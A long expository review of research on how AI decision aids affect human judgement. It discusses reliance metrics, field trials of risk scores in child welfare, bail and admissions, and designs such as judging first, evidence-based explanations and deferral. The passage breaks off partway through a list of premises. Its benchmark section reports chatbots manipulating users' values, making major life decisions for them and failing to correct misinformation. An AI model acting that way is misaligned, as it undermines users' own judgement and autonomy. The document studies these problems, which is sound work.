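Weight of advice can't separate learning from deference. One doctor, surprised by the tool's score, reopens the patient's file, finds a family history of cancer that she had overlooked, and concludes that 60% fits the evidence. Her colleague doesn't reopen the file, but moves three quarters of the way toward the score because the tool is usually right. Both have a weight of advice of 0.75. The colleague may be using a good tool sensibly, but if the score had come from another patient's blood test, only the first doctor would have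 been likely to notice.

The weight is also a poor guide to the decision. Under the hospital's 10% threshold, estimates of 30% and 60% both lead to a biopsy, but a move from 9% to 11% would change what the doctor does.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants revised their forecasts after seeing advice from one of three sources. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.38 when it came from an "enterprise" AI, 0.41 from a "personal" AI and 0.44 from a human expert. These figures fit an older finding, described in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), that people stay too close to their first estimates.

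The averages depend on choices about the data. The researchers excluded rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first forecast, because a tiny revision could then count as complete adoption. They also changed weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Someone who first forecasts 30, sees advice of 70 and revises to 20 has a weight of −0.25. The rule changes this to 0, the same weight as for someone who ignored the advice, even though she moved away from it. An average of 0.4 could mean that everybody moved two fifths of the way towards the advice, or that 40% of people adopted it and the rest ignored it.

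Researchers can learn more by varying the reasons that accompany the advice. The ChatGPT study found that advice influenced moral judgements with or without a justification. If unexplained advice moves people about as much as explained advice, the stated reasons probably didn't persuade them, though people may have thought of their own reasons.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Suppose a doctor classifies 100 scans as healthy or diseased, first alone and then with a tool that is wrong on 20 of them.

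| Tool's advice | Her first answer | Number of scans | Final answers that match the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |

Her final answer matches the tool's on 11 of the 20 scans the tool got wrong, an over-reliance rate of 55%. But she had already made the same mistake on eight of those scans, so the tool misled her on only three. She gets 84 scans right with the tool's help and 72 without it, while the tool alone gets 80 right.

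In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed measures that exclude cases where the user and the tool agreed from the start. Relative self-reliance is the share of a user's initially right answers that she keeps when the tool is wrong. For example, if she keeps 9 of 12, it is 75%. Relative AI reliance is the share of her initially wrong answers that she corrects when the tool is right. If she corrects 15 of 20, it is also 75%. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this approach.

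Schemmer's two measures leave out cases where the user initially agreed with the AI, but the AI may displace the user's judgement in those cases too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. For example, a doctor who would have ordered a second scan may decide against it once the tool confirms her guess.

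All these rates also need a ground truth. A later test can show whether a patient had the disease, but whether he should have had a biopsy depends partly on his own threshold. If evaluators treat the screen's recommendation as correct, they will count a patient who declines for his own reasons as under-relying on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, and that people may follow advice despite reservations about the system that gives it.

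### Benchmarks from decision theory

Even when a correct answer exists, it can be unfair to judge a person's reliance on advice against it. A doctor who follows advice that was 90% likely to be right has decided well, but if the advice turns out to be wrong, her decision adds to the over-reliance rate. Liu and colleagues argue that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for how little the person knew at the time.

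*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures displaced judgement by comparing users with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best use of it. It defines reliance as the probability that a user goes with the AI when her own answer differs. In each such case, the ideal decision-maker picks the answer more likely to lead to a good outcome.

Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree on 100 scans. Each scan has two possible answers, so her own answer is right whenever the tool's is wrong. The tool is right on 80% of the 60 clear scans and 30% of the 40 blurred ones. The doctor follows it on 70 scans, 50 clear and 20 blurred.

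| Way of deciding | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always keep her own answer | 40 |
| Always follow the tool | 60 |
| Follow the tool on clear scans only | 76 |
| Follow the tool 70 times, on the best-chosen scans | 72 |
| What she actually does | 62 |

The baseline is the better of the two fixed policies, with 60 correct answers, and the benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's 76. She could therefore gain at most 16 correct answers by combining her judgement with the tool's. She loses 76 − 72 = 4 of these, or 25% of the possible gain, by following the tool ten times too often, which the paper calls reliance loss. She loses another 72 − 62 = 10, or 63%, by following it on the wrong scans, which the paper calls discrimination loss. Advising her to trust the tool less would address only the smaller loss, and she would gain more from learning which scans it reads badly.

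The paper applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers hadn't improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who saw the AI's accuracy did better than people who saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer. Both groups lost about as much from how often they followed the AI, but the first group was better at telling when to follow it.

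The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than its importance. When every case is different, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on cases identical to a given one. The main analysis therefore assumes that the ideal decision-maker could have known each case's recorded outcome, which sets the benchmark too high. The researchers also ran the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which sets the benchmark too low, and report that their conclusions held.

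Later work measures what the tool adds to a particular person's knowledge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of an AI's information as the improvement it allows beyond what the person could achieve with her own information. If a tool gets better at detecting what a specialist already sees, it will score higher when tested alone but give her almost nothing new. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) tests whether college advisers act on information that their algorithm lacks, without relying on the ideal decision-maker. It estimates that advisers plausibly used such information to target about two thirds of their interventions, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*.

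These benchmarks still depend on a payoff, which for a biopsy requires choosing a cost ratio. Researchers could use each patient's own ratio, but they would first have to ask for it. A low loss also does not prove independent judgement, because a doctor would have zero loss if the screen told her exactly when to follow the tool and she obeyed.

Green and Chen measured risk estimates and decisions in separate groups. Because their method tests whether people weigh risk differently when they have the tool, it does not require knowing which decision is correct.

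### Child-welfare workers with the wrong scores

A software fault let researchers see how professionals respond when a tool shows them incorrect scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the child's predicted risk of removal from home is in the highest range, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, though a worker can decline it with a supervisor's approval. For a time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so the displayed score sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced.

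*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction and recalculated their scores. If workers had followed the displayed scores blindly, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score at the same rate, whatever the recalculated score. But among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the displayed score understated and around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were less successful at spotting overstated risk, except among the highest scores.

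The tool still influenced them. Among reports that the recalculated score placed in the mandatory group, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards.

The recalculated score is the one the model would have produced without the fault. It doesn't prove that a child was in danger, but the investigators' findings support the workers' decisions. In the 11-to-15 range, more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

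The study was retrospective and did not assign errors at random. Some scores also differed because records changed as cases developed. If an investigation led staff to add details that raised the recalculated score, the decision would partly explain the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes probably mattered less than the database fault.

### Three randomised trials

Random assignment avoids this problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave a judge the scores and a recommendation if the case number was even, and neither if it was odd. The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. The table shows how often the judge released people on a signed promise to return, with no cash payment required.

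| | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79% | 84% |
| Men | 74% | 72% |
| Everyone | 75% | 74% |

Overall, the assessment made almost no difference. But the figures for women and men moved in opposite directions, and a fuller analysis suggested that the assessment made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. The data included only 400 women, so this could be chance, and Imai and colleagues call the evidence no more than suggestive.

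They also propose a better test than the average. Some defendants would stay out of trouble whatever the judge decided, and others would do so only if she detained them. A useful assessment should make her more lenient with the first group and stricter with the second. Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, because the judge makes only one decision about him. Researchers have to estimate his group from the records, and the judge may have known about a job or a family that the records omit.

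*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) has a larger sample and also has data on what the decision-makers discussed. In one American county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For some of 4,681 reports, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. They looked it up in at least 73% of those decisions.

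The investigation rate did not change, and children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. But the teams chose different children, investigating more of those who were later found to have suffered harm and fewer of those in better health. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. The teams' notes also changed. With the tool, the teams seem to have paid more attention to family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances, which the score did not include.

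This looks more like learning than displacement, because the teams used the score as a reason to look elsewhere and did not adopt its ranking. The notes are weaker evidence than the hospital records, since they show which subjects came up but not what determined the decision.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a randomized trial at a selective American university, which trained two models on slightly different past data to predict admission. The models were about equally accurate but placed 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from. The screen did not display any uncertainty, despite the paper's title.

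The researchers measured "algorithmic sensitivity", how much an applicant's chance of admission changes when officers see the higher score instead of the lower one. This measure doesn't require deciding who deserved a place. Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers' conclusion that decisions were "largely invariant" to the choice of model is slightly too strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score. At the top of the interval, showing officers the higher score would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

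### Why professionals moved less

In these four settings, professionals changed their decisions less than many laboratory participants do. One likely reason is that they knew more. The hotline workers had heard the call, could look up the family's records, and had made such decisions before the tool existed. Admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters. By contrast, 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, and nearly half gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. Someone with only a short profile and a score has little reason to depart from the score.

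Users were also under less pressure to follow the tools. The university presented its score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone, unlike a case manager's 1% target. However, none of the four studies varied the users' experience or the pressure on them, so these explanations remain plausible guesses.

Another reason is limited capacity, which has nothing to do with judgement. When capacity fixes the total, a tool can change only who is selected. Allegheny County investigates about as many reports as its staff can handle, and its overall investigation rate stayed at around 45% after the tool arrived. A university is similarly limited by its number of places.

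Resisting a tool is not always good judgement. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a study of bail reform in Kentucky that found judges departed from a recommended default more often to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

### What a null result can hide

A tool can affect how people decide while leaving the average decision almost the same. A judge who becomes more lenient with women and stricter with men may release the same share of people as before. A child-protection team can investigate the same number of families but choose different ones. In Green and Chen's loans experiment, lower estimates of risk and greater caution nearly cancelled each other out, so the rejection rate barely changed.

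The researchers who ran the admissions trial point out that officers may have given the score little weight, or given it a lot of weight but ignored modest differences between scores. The trial also had no group without a score, so if having any score led officers to read essays less carefully, this would have affected both groups equally and the comparison would not have revealed it.

### Testing chatbots with simulated users

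People who ask a chatbot for advice seldom write down their own answer first, and the question may have no correct answer. Researchers can instead test whether the chatbot behaves in ways that support the user's own decision. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six such behaviours. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote messages from imaginary users and checked their quality. The researchers sent 500 messages per behaviour to each of 25 chatbot models, and another model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for specified faults. For example, a reply lost seven points if it gave a student the final answer when she had asked only for guidance.

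| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Has an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the chatbot to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
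| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Company averages on deferring important decisions ranged from 17.8% for xAI to 59.5% for Anthropic. Newer models did not always score higher. Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Companies have since released successors to the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, so the scores may not describe current chatbots.

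To check the grading, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58. A typical person's agreement with the average of the other people was only 0.32. This makes o3 a reasonable substitute for a panel of online workers, though the people agreed little with one another about what supports a user's agency.

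The benchmark measures the chatbot's behaviour, not its effect on users' judgement. A user who asks a chatbot to choose between two jobs may be delegating on purpose, but the chatbot loses points if it chooses for her. Other users might resent a clarifying question when they wanted a quick answer. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such disagreements and warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

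The simulated users sent only one message each, in English, but a chatbot may influence a real person gradually. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated patients did much better than real ones. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing real users' conversations with Claude, but they could rarely tell what those users valued or did next.

### Asking users how free they felt

Researchers can also ask users, for example, whether they felt free to disagree or whether the decision was their own. Their answers may be the only evidence of pressure that the records don't show, such as a case manager's fear of missing a target.

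Such questions seem less common than one might expect. Raees and Papangelis list ratings of confidence, trust, mental demand, usefulness and understanding as common in their 22 studies. None of these measures whether the user decided for her own reasons. Raees and Papangelis also warn that people may express great trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and that such ratings need not match what people do.

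Similarly, felt autonomy can differ from behaviour. The biopsy patient who never learned about the hospital's threshold would probably report that nobody had pressured him. Most people who used Jakesch and colleagues' slanted writing assistant did not notice the slant, so they could hardly have reported its influence. Conversely, a doctor may resent an on-screen warning and feel less free, even though it makes her check a result and reach a conclusion she can defend. A questionnaire can therefore reveal unwanted pressure, but a high score for felt autonomy does not rule out displacement.

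### A study that could detect displacement

A sound study of the biopsy tool would need to combine several of these measures. Before anyone sees the tool's output, the doctor would record her estimate of the risk and the patient would say at what risk he would want a biopsy. Answering might change how they think, so a random half would skip these questions. Researchers would then randomly assign patients to one of three groups, in which doctor and patient would see no output from the tool, a calibrated risk estimate, or that estimate and a recommendation.

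Within the group that gets a recommendation, they would also set the threshold at 5% for some patients and 10% for others. Patients with an 8% risk would then see the same risk but opposite recommendations. Suppose 80 of 100 accept the biopsy when the screen recommends it, and 50 of 100 do when it doesn't. The 30-point difference can't come from information about the risk, because both groups saw the same risk. This applies the admissions trial's test of algorithmic sensitivity to a standard instead of a prediction.

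Some of those 30 patients might have chosen to rely on the hospital's judgement, so researchers would afterwards ask each patient whether he knew that the recommendation depended on a threshold, who he thought had set it, and whether he had wanted to follow the recommendation. The clearest case of displacement would be a man who had said he would accept a biopsy only above 20%, had one at 8% because the screen recommended it, and did not know about the threshold. A man who had changed his threshold after talking to his doctor might instead have learned something. Asking him for his reasons again a few weeks later, without the screen, would help show whether he still held them.

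Researchers would also need the doctors' notes, the patients' later health, and results for different groups of patients, since an average could hide opposite changes. The doctors would have to work under their usual time limits and with the usual consequences for an override. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of five points instead of 30, the study would need roughly 1,600 patients for each of the two thresholds. The hospital could ethically assign those thresholds at random only if it considered both defensible, as the university did with its two models.

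## Which designs leave the user a real choice?

If such a study found that "biopsy recommended" was displacing patients' judgement, the hospital would have to decide what to show instead. Showing the risk and letting patients apply their own thresholds would let them weigh the decision themselves. It would not help a doctor who adopts every score without checking it, or a patient who would choose a repeat scan but hasn't been told it is an option. A design may protect the user's information, her options or her ability to weigh them, and protecting that ability may do nothing for her options. Most of these designs also require time or effort from her.

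### Asking for the user's judgement first

One simple change is to make the user answer before seeing the tool's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people as they decide so that they think before accepting an answer. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the first design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and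 an explanation immediately or had no AI.

| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the harm from wrong advice by a little under half, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that writing down an answer works better than a delay.

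Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also report that these designs gave more help with complete answers, which included the replacement, to people who enjoy hard thinking than to others. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

Professionals may respond differently because they have established ways of working. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, and those who judged first did so 65% of the time. Judging first reduced agreement with the AI whether the AI was right or wrong, and overall accuracy was nearly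 the same (91% and 90%).

The radiologists who judged first changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, and they found its advice less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. Fogliato and colleagues found that judging first took no more time, but they had too few participants to rule out a modest delay. Judging first can therefore make doctors less open to a good tool as well as protect them from a bad one.

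A larger experiment found clearer evidence that judging before seeing AI advice protects users from misleading advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it, or without it. Half of the advice was deliberately misleading. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first chose the experts' answer 54% of the time, compared with 37% of those who saw the advice first. When it was good, the figures were 65% and 66%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

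The benefit of judging first depends on how often the advice is bad. If the one-point loss with good advice is real, judging first improves average accuracy only when more than about 6% of the advice is misleading. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and the "correct" answers were the responses a panel judged best.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. The paper also says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has tested cognitive forcing against manipulation in longer chatbot conversations.

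A less intrusive version shows the AI's advice only when it disagrees with the user's first answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people followed advice less when they saw it only after such a disagreement. They kept their first answer 84% of the time when it was right and the advice was wrong, but only 41% of the time when it was wrong and the advice was right. Their overall performance did not differ significantly from that of people who always saw the advice.

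In the biopsy example, the doctor would write down her own estimate of the risk before seeing the tool's 20%. This protects her reading of the evidence, but it doesn't help the patient weigh the risk unless somebody also asks him what risk he would accept. Having the doctor estimate first may still reassure him. In an experiment with invented consultations, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor formed her own assessment first.

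### Giving evidence instead of a verdict

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most tools recommend an answer and then justify it. In what he calls evaluative AI, the tool gives evidence for and against each possibility, including those the user suggests, and doesn't have to recommend one.

One way to calculate this evidence is

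weight of evidence = ln [P(evidence given cancer) / P(evidence given no cancer)].

Suppose a patient's risk of cancer before any tests is about 14%, or odds of 1 to 6. He has an abnormal blood result that is three times as common in people with cancer as in people without it, so its weight is ln 3, or +1.10. His scan has a feature that is half as common in people with cancer, so its weight is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether he has cancer, their weights add up to 0.41, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The new odds are 1 to 4, a risk of 20%.

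A doctor who sees only "20%" can't tell how much of that risk comes from the blood result. If she sees the weights and knows that a recent infection explains the abnormal result, she can leave out the +1.10 it added. The odds then fall to 1 to 12, a risk of about 8%, which is below the hospital's threshold.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with human participants. The approach led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than either a recommendation or an explanation alone. Participants also rejected correct advice slightly more often than when they were given a recommendation. The evidence for most other alternatives to recommendations is weaker, but these experiments don't establish that a doctor with ten minutes per patient would use the weights as carefully as the participants did.

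The main drawback is the extra work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that people may prefer a simple recommendation, and suggests presenting evidence for and against when the decision is serious and the user has time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best when an organisation has to make decisions on a large scale.

Showing evidence for several possibilities keeps the user informed and can widen her view of what might be wrong. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), for example, presents a web application that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. But a list of diagnoses doesn't show the patient what he could do. He can't learn from evidence against cancer that he could repeat the scan in six months, or how to compare that with having a biopsy now.

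In *Beyond End Predictions*, Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) want builders to question whether a tool should give a final prediction. They argue that tools are designed to give one mainly because it suits the available data and methods. They propose that builders first study what makes a decision difficult and then supply information that helps with that difficulty. For the biopsy, a tool could outline the suspicious area on the scan and measure how much it has grown since the last scan, leaving the doctor to judge the risk.

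The position paper cites research in which people learned about a subject from an AI's explanations only when the AI made no prediction, which is a good reason to expect doctors to keep more of their skill. But the paper reports no experiment of its own, and developers would need new data in which experts had labelled the intermediate steps.

Showing only measurements could also leave the patient worse off. If the tool reports only that the suspicious area has grown by two millimetres, he can't compare this with a 10% or 20% risk threshold. He depends on the doctor to turn the measurement into a risk, and she may do so less accurately than the model. The doctor would regain the prediction step, but the patient would lose a number he could have used. Showing the measurements first and the calibrated risk afterwards would avoid this, though it would bring back some of the doctor's temptation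 to skip the measurements.

### Letting users set the aim

The designs discussed so far do not change the model's objective. *CACTUS* (Das and Endert, 2021) is an early system that lets users do so. It displays the parts of an objective function and their weights, and users can alter the weights, retrain the model and compare the results. It also points out contradictory instructions, such as when a user has marked the same records both as good examples to learn from and as noise to ignore.

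In a test of CACTUS with 14 graduate students who could program, 13 found the conflicts they were asked to look for. All of them resolved conflicts, although the system failed to record two students' changes. Das and Endert did not compare CACTUS with another system, so their claim that it is quicker than writing code is untested. One student said of the tasks that "doing them well took more background knowledge than I had".

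The students could change the objective function but not the goal, because the researchers asked them to improve accuracy. The conflicts in their instructions also differ from those a patient faces. A record can't sensibly be both a good example and noise, so one instruction has to be dropped. A patient who wants to avoid both a missed cancer and a needless biopsy has two reasonable aims and needs help balancing them. Retraining a model for each patient would also be impractical, so in medicine it makes more sense to keep one forecast and let the patient adjust how the tool uses it.

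A patient can make a real choice only if he knows what he wants. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* (Macri and Roberts, 2023) offers a guide for finding out. The doctor first considers whether the AI is suitable for her practice, then checks that she and the patient understand his illness in the same way. She asks what matters most to him. They then review the options, including whether to use AI, and choose the one that best fits his values.

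This order protects the weighing step because the patient states his priorities before a recommendation can influence them. It also gives him a chance to mention that he is caring for his wife until the spring. However, the values listed in the guide, such as privacy, trust and compassion, mostly concern how the hospital uses AI. A doctor could go through them all without learning whether the patient considers a missed cancer four or nineteen times as bad as a needless biopsy. Macri and Roberts had not yet tried the guide in practice, and the conversation would take time that a busy clinic may not have.

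### What patients say they want

Patients' own preferences do not clearly favor any one design. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 American adults in the summer of 2024. Each read six scenarios, including one about a lung biopsy after a chest X-ray showed possible cancer. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator, or a doctor with AI.

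People trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. Compared with a doctor using a calculator, the odds of trusting rather than distrusting a recommendation were 35% higher for a doctor alone and 41% lower for a doctor with AI. Yet when asked which they would prefer, 46% to 54% chose the doctor with a calculator in every scenario except depression, where slightly more chose the doctor alone. Only 18% to 21% preferred the doctor with AI. The source of a recommendation had less effect on whether people expected to follow it. The odds of expecting to follow it were 16% lower with AI than with a calculator, and did not differ significantly between a doctor alone and a doctor with a calculator.

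The survey had told participants that calculators can easily explain their results and that AI can't always do so. Their answers may therefore reflect a preference for explanations more than a dislike of AI, and an AI tool that showed its reasoning might do better. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions probably influenced the results. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and the participants came from an online panel.

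When asked about their concerns, some people brought up their own role in the decision without being prompted. About 8% of comments on doctors mentioned deciding together, compared with 6% for calculators and 4% for AI. One person welcomed calculators but added, "in the end, I want to decide". These percentages don't measure how many people want to decide, because the question only asked what worried them. The survey gives the hospital a reason to explain its scores, but it doesn't show which screen the hospital should use, because it didn't vary whether patients could set a threshold or see more options.

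### When the system hands over some cases

Some systems decide certain cases themselves and leave the rest to a person. Researchers call it abstention when a system gives no answer, and deferral when it passes the case to someone else. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues argue that algorithms should be able to withhold an answer when uncertainty is high, since builders often force them to give one anyway.

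A basic rule for handing cases to a doctor uses only the model's estimate of the patient's risk, p. A "no biopsy" recommendation has probability p of being wrong, and a "biopsy" recommendation has probability 1 − p. Suppose the builder counts both errors equally and treats using a doctor's attention as one fifth as bad as an error. The tool then hands over a case when the risk is between 20% and 80%, because either recommendation would have more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

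Under this rule, the tool would never hand over the cases of the two men with an 8% risk. It would send both home, although the one with a 5% threshold would want a biopsy.

Weighing the errors and the doctor's time helps. If a missed cancer counts as nine needless biopsies and a doctor's attention as half a needless biopsy, the expected loss at cancer risk p is 9p for waiting and 1 − p for a biopsy. The tool hands over a case when both are above 0.5, which happens when the risk is between about 6% and 50%. Both men would now see a doctor, but a man with a 55% risk who wants to wait until the spring would not.

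Builders can also train a deferral rule to allow for how good the doctor is. They need past cases that include the doctor's decision as well as the correct answer. Alongside the prediction, the model learns a second output, s, which is the probability of handing over the case. Training minimises the average of

(1 − s) × tool's error + s × (doctor's error + fee),

where the fee is the price of the doctor's time. Suppose that on blurred scans the tool is wrong 30% of the time and doctors 15%, and that the fee is 0.05. Keeping such a case costs 0.30 on average and handing it over costs 0.20, so training pushes s towards 1. On clear scans, where the tool is wrong 5% of the time and doctors 10%, keeping the case costs 0.05 and handing it over costs 0.15, so s goes towards 0. In use, the system hands over the cases in which s is above a cut-off.

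A tool that decides some cases and defers the rest to a person can give that person more time for the decisions that need it. If the tool decides 900 of 1,000 cases, a doctor can spend ten times as long on each of the remaining 100. But the system then selects which cases she decides, and a rule trained to minimize errors selects them by comparing her error rate with the model's. If the "correct" answer is an expert panel's recommendation, a doctor who respected her patients' wishes to wait will be scored as making many errors. The trained system will then send her fewer of the cases in which patients' wishes matter most.

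A tool that only withholds its recommendation leaves every decision to the doctor, because she still sees every patient. A tool that defers decides some cases itself and hands the rest to the doctor, so it protects the user's choice only in the cases it hands over. The hospital could reduce the loss of choice in the other cases by telling patients when the tool has decided their case and letting them ask for a doctor's decision.

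### Contesting or declining an output

A patient's right to ask for another decision is more useful if he knows what he is objecting to. He might think that the tool used an outdated blood result, that the threshold doesn't suit him, or that a repeat scan should have been among the options. Correcting the record would deal with the first objection, but the second requires a different threshold and the third another option. If the form only lets him request "a review", all three objections may go to someone who can only run the model again.

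Subías-Beltrán and colleagues want users to be able to challenge a suggestion and change it to fit their preferences. They think current systems are far from allowing this, partly because the explanations give users nothing to act on. An explanation also has to be easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A patient who had an infection in the week of 3 March could easily check the explanation "High risk because of the blood result of 3 March", but not a chart of 200 weighted variables.

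A separate choice is whether to use the tool at all. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues say that a system should suggest alternatives to its own use, and they mention the opt-out provisions in European and Californian privacy law. But their audit question on this point covers only whether the system can forget a person's data, a technical problem that researchers haven't fully solved. The biopsy patient may want a doctor to decide without the score, which requires no new technology, and may not care whether the system keeps his data.

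Patients also need a reasonable alternative to the score. If those who decline it wait six months for an appointment and the others wait a week, few will decline. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues call it forced over-reliance when people have to use a system to avoid exclusion. Doctors need to be free to override the score too. If a doctor has to justify every override to her manager, a patient's objection won't help him much.

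### An audit of the biopsy tool

The hospital could look for such problems before it buys the tool. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues offer audit questions on fourteen points at which machine learning can affect autonomy, from the quality of the data to the loss of skills. Four of them apply directly to the designs above:

| Subject | What the auditor asks | Answer for the original biopsy tool |
|---|---|---|
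| Options | Are the possible outputs rich enough for the user to define the decision, and how did the builders check? | No. The screen shows only "biopsy" or "no biopsy", so a repeat scan never appears. |
| Defaults | Does the system make default decisions, and how do the builders assess their effects? | Yes. The 10% threshold applies to everyone, and nobody has asked how many patients would choose another. |
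| Explanation | Can the user see the reasons for an output in a form that lets her respond? | No. The screen shows neither the threshold nor the test results behind the score. |
| Feedback loops | Do the input data depend on earlier models, and how do the builders deal with this? | They will after retraining, because pathologists will mostly see tissue from patients the tool sent to them. |

The hospital could fix the first three problems by changing the screen. It could add the repeat scan, show the risk next to a threshold that patients can change, and list the test results that contributed most. The feedback loop is harder to fix, because cancers among patients who never have a biopsy may not reach the records. The hospital would have to follow those patients for years, or offer biopsies to some of them despite their low scores.

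The questions don't define how many options are enough. They leave that judgement to the practitioners who built the system, who have an interest in a favourable answer. None of the questions is directly about who chose the cost ratio, though a careful auditor would get to that through the question about defaults.

Subías-Beltrán and colleagues have not checked the list against outcomes, so a tool that does well on it may not leave people any freer to decide. The hospital could repeat the randomised study of its tool with the revised screen to find out whether that screen does.

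## Should users' choices be restricted when that makes decisions more accurate?

Adding a repeat scan to the biopsy screen gives the patient another option. A builder could also remove options. In some experiments, people decided more accurately when a system ruled out most of the answers and made them choose from the rest.

The argument for restricting users in this way has four premises:

1. The task has a correct answer.
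2. The system rarely rules out that answer.
3. Users who can ignore the system do worse than users who can't.
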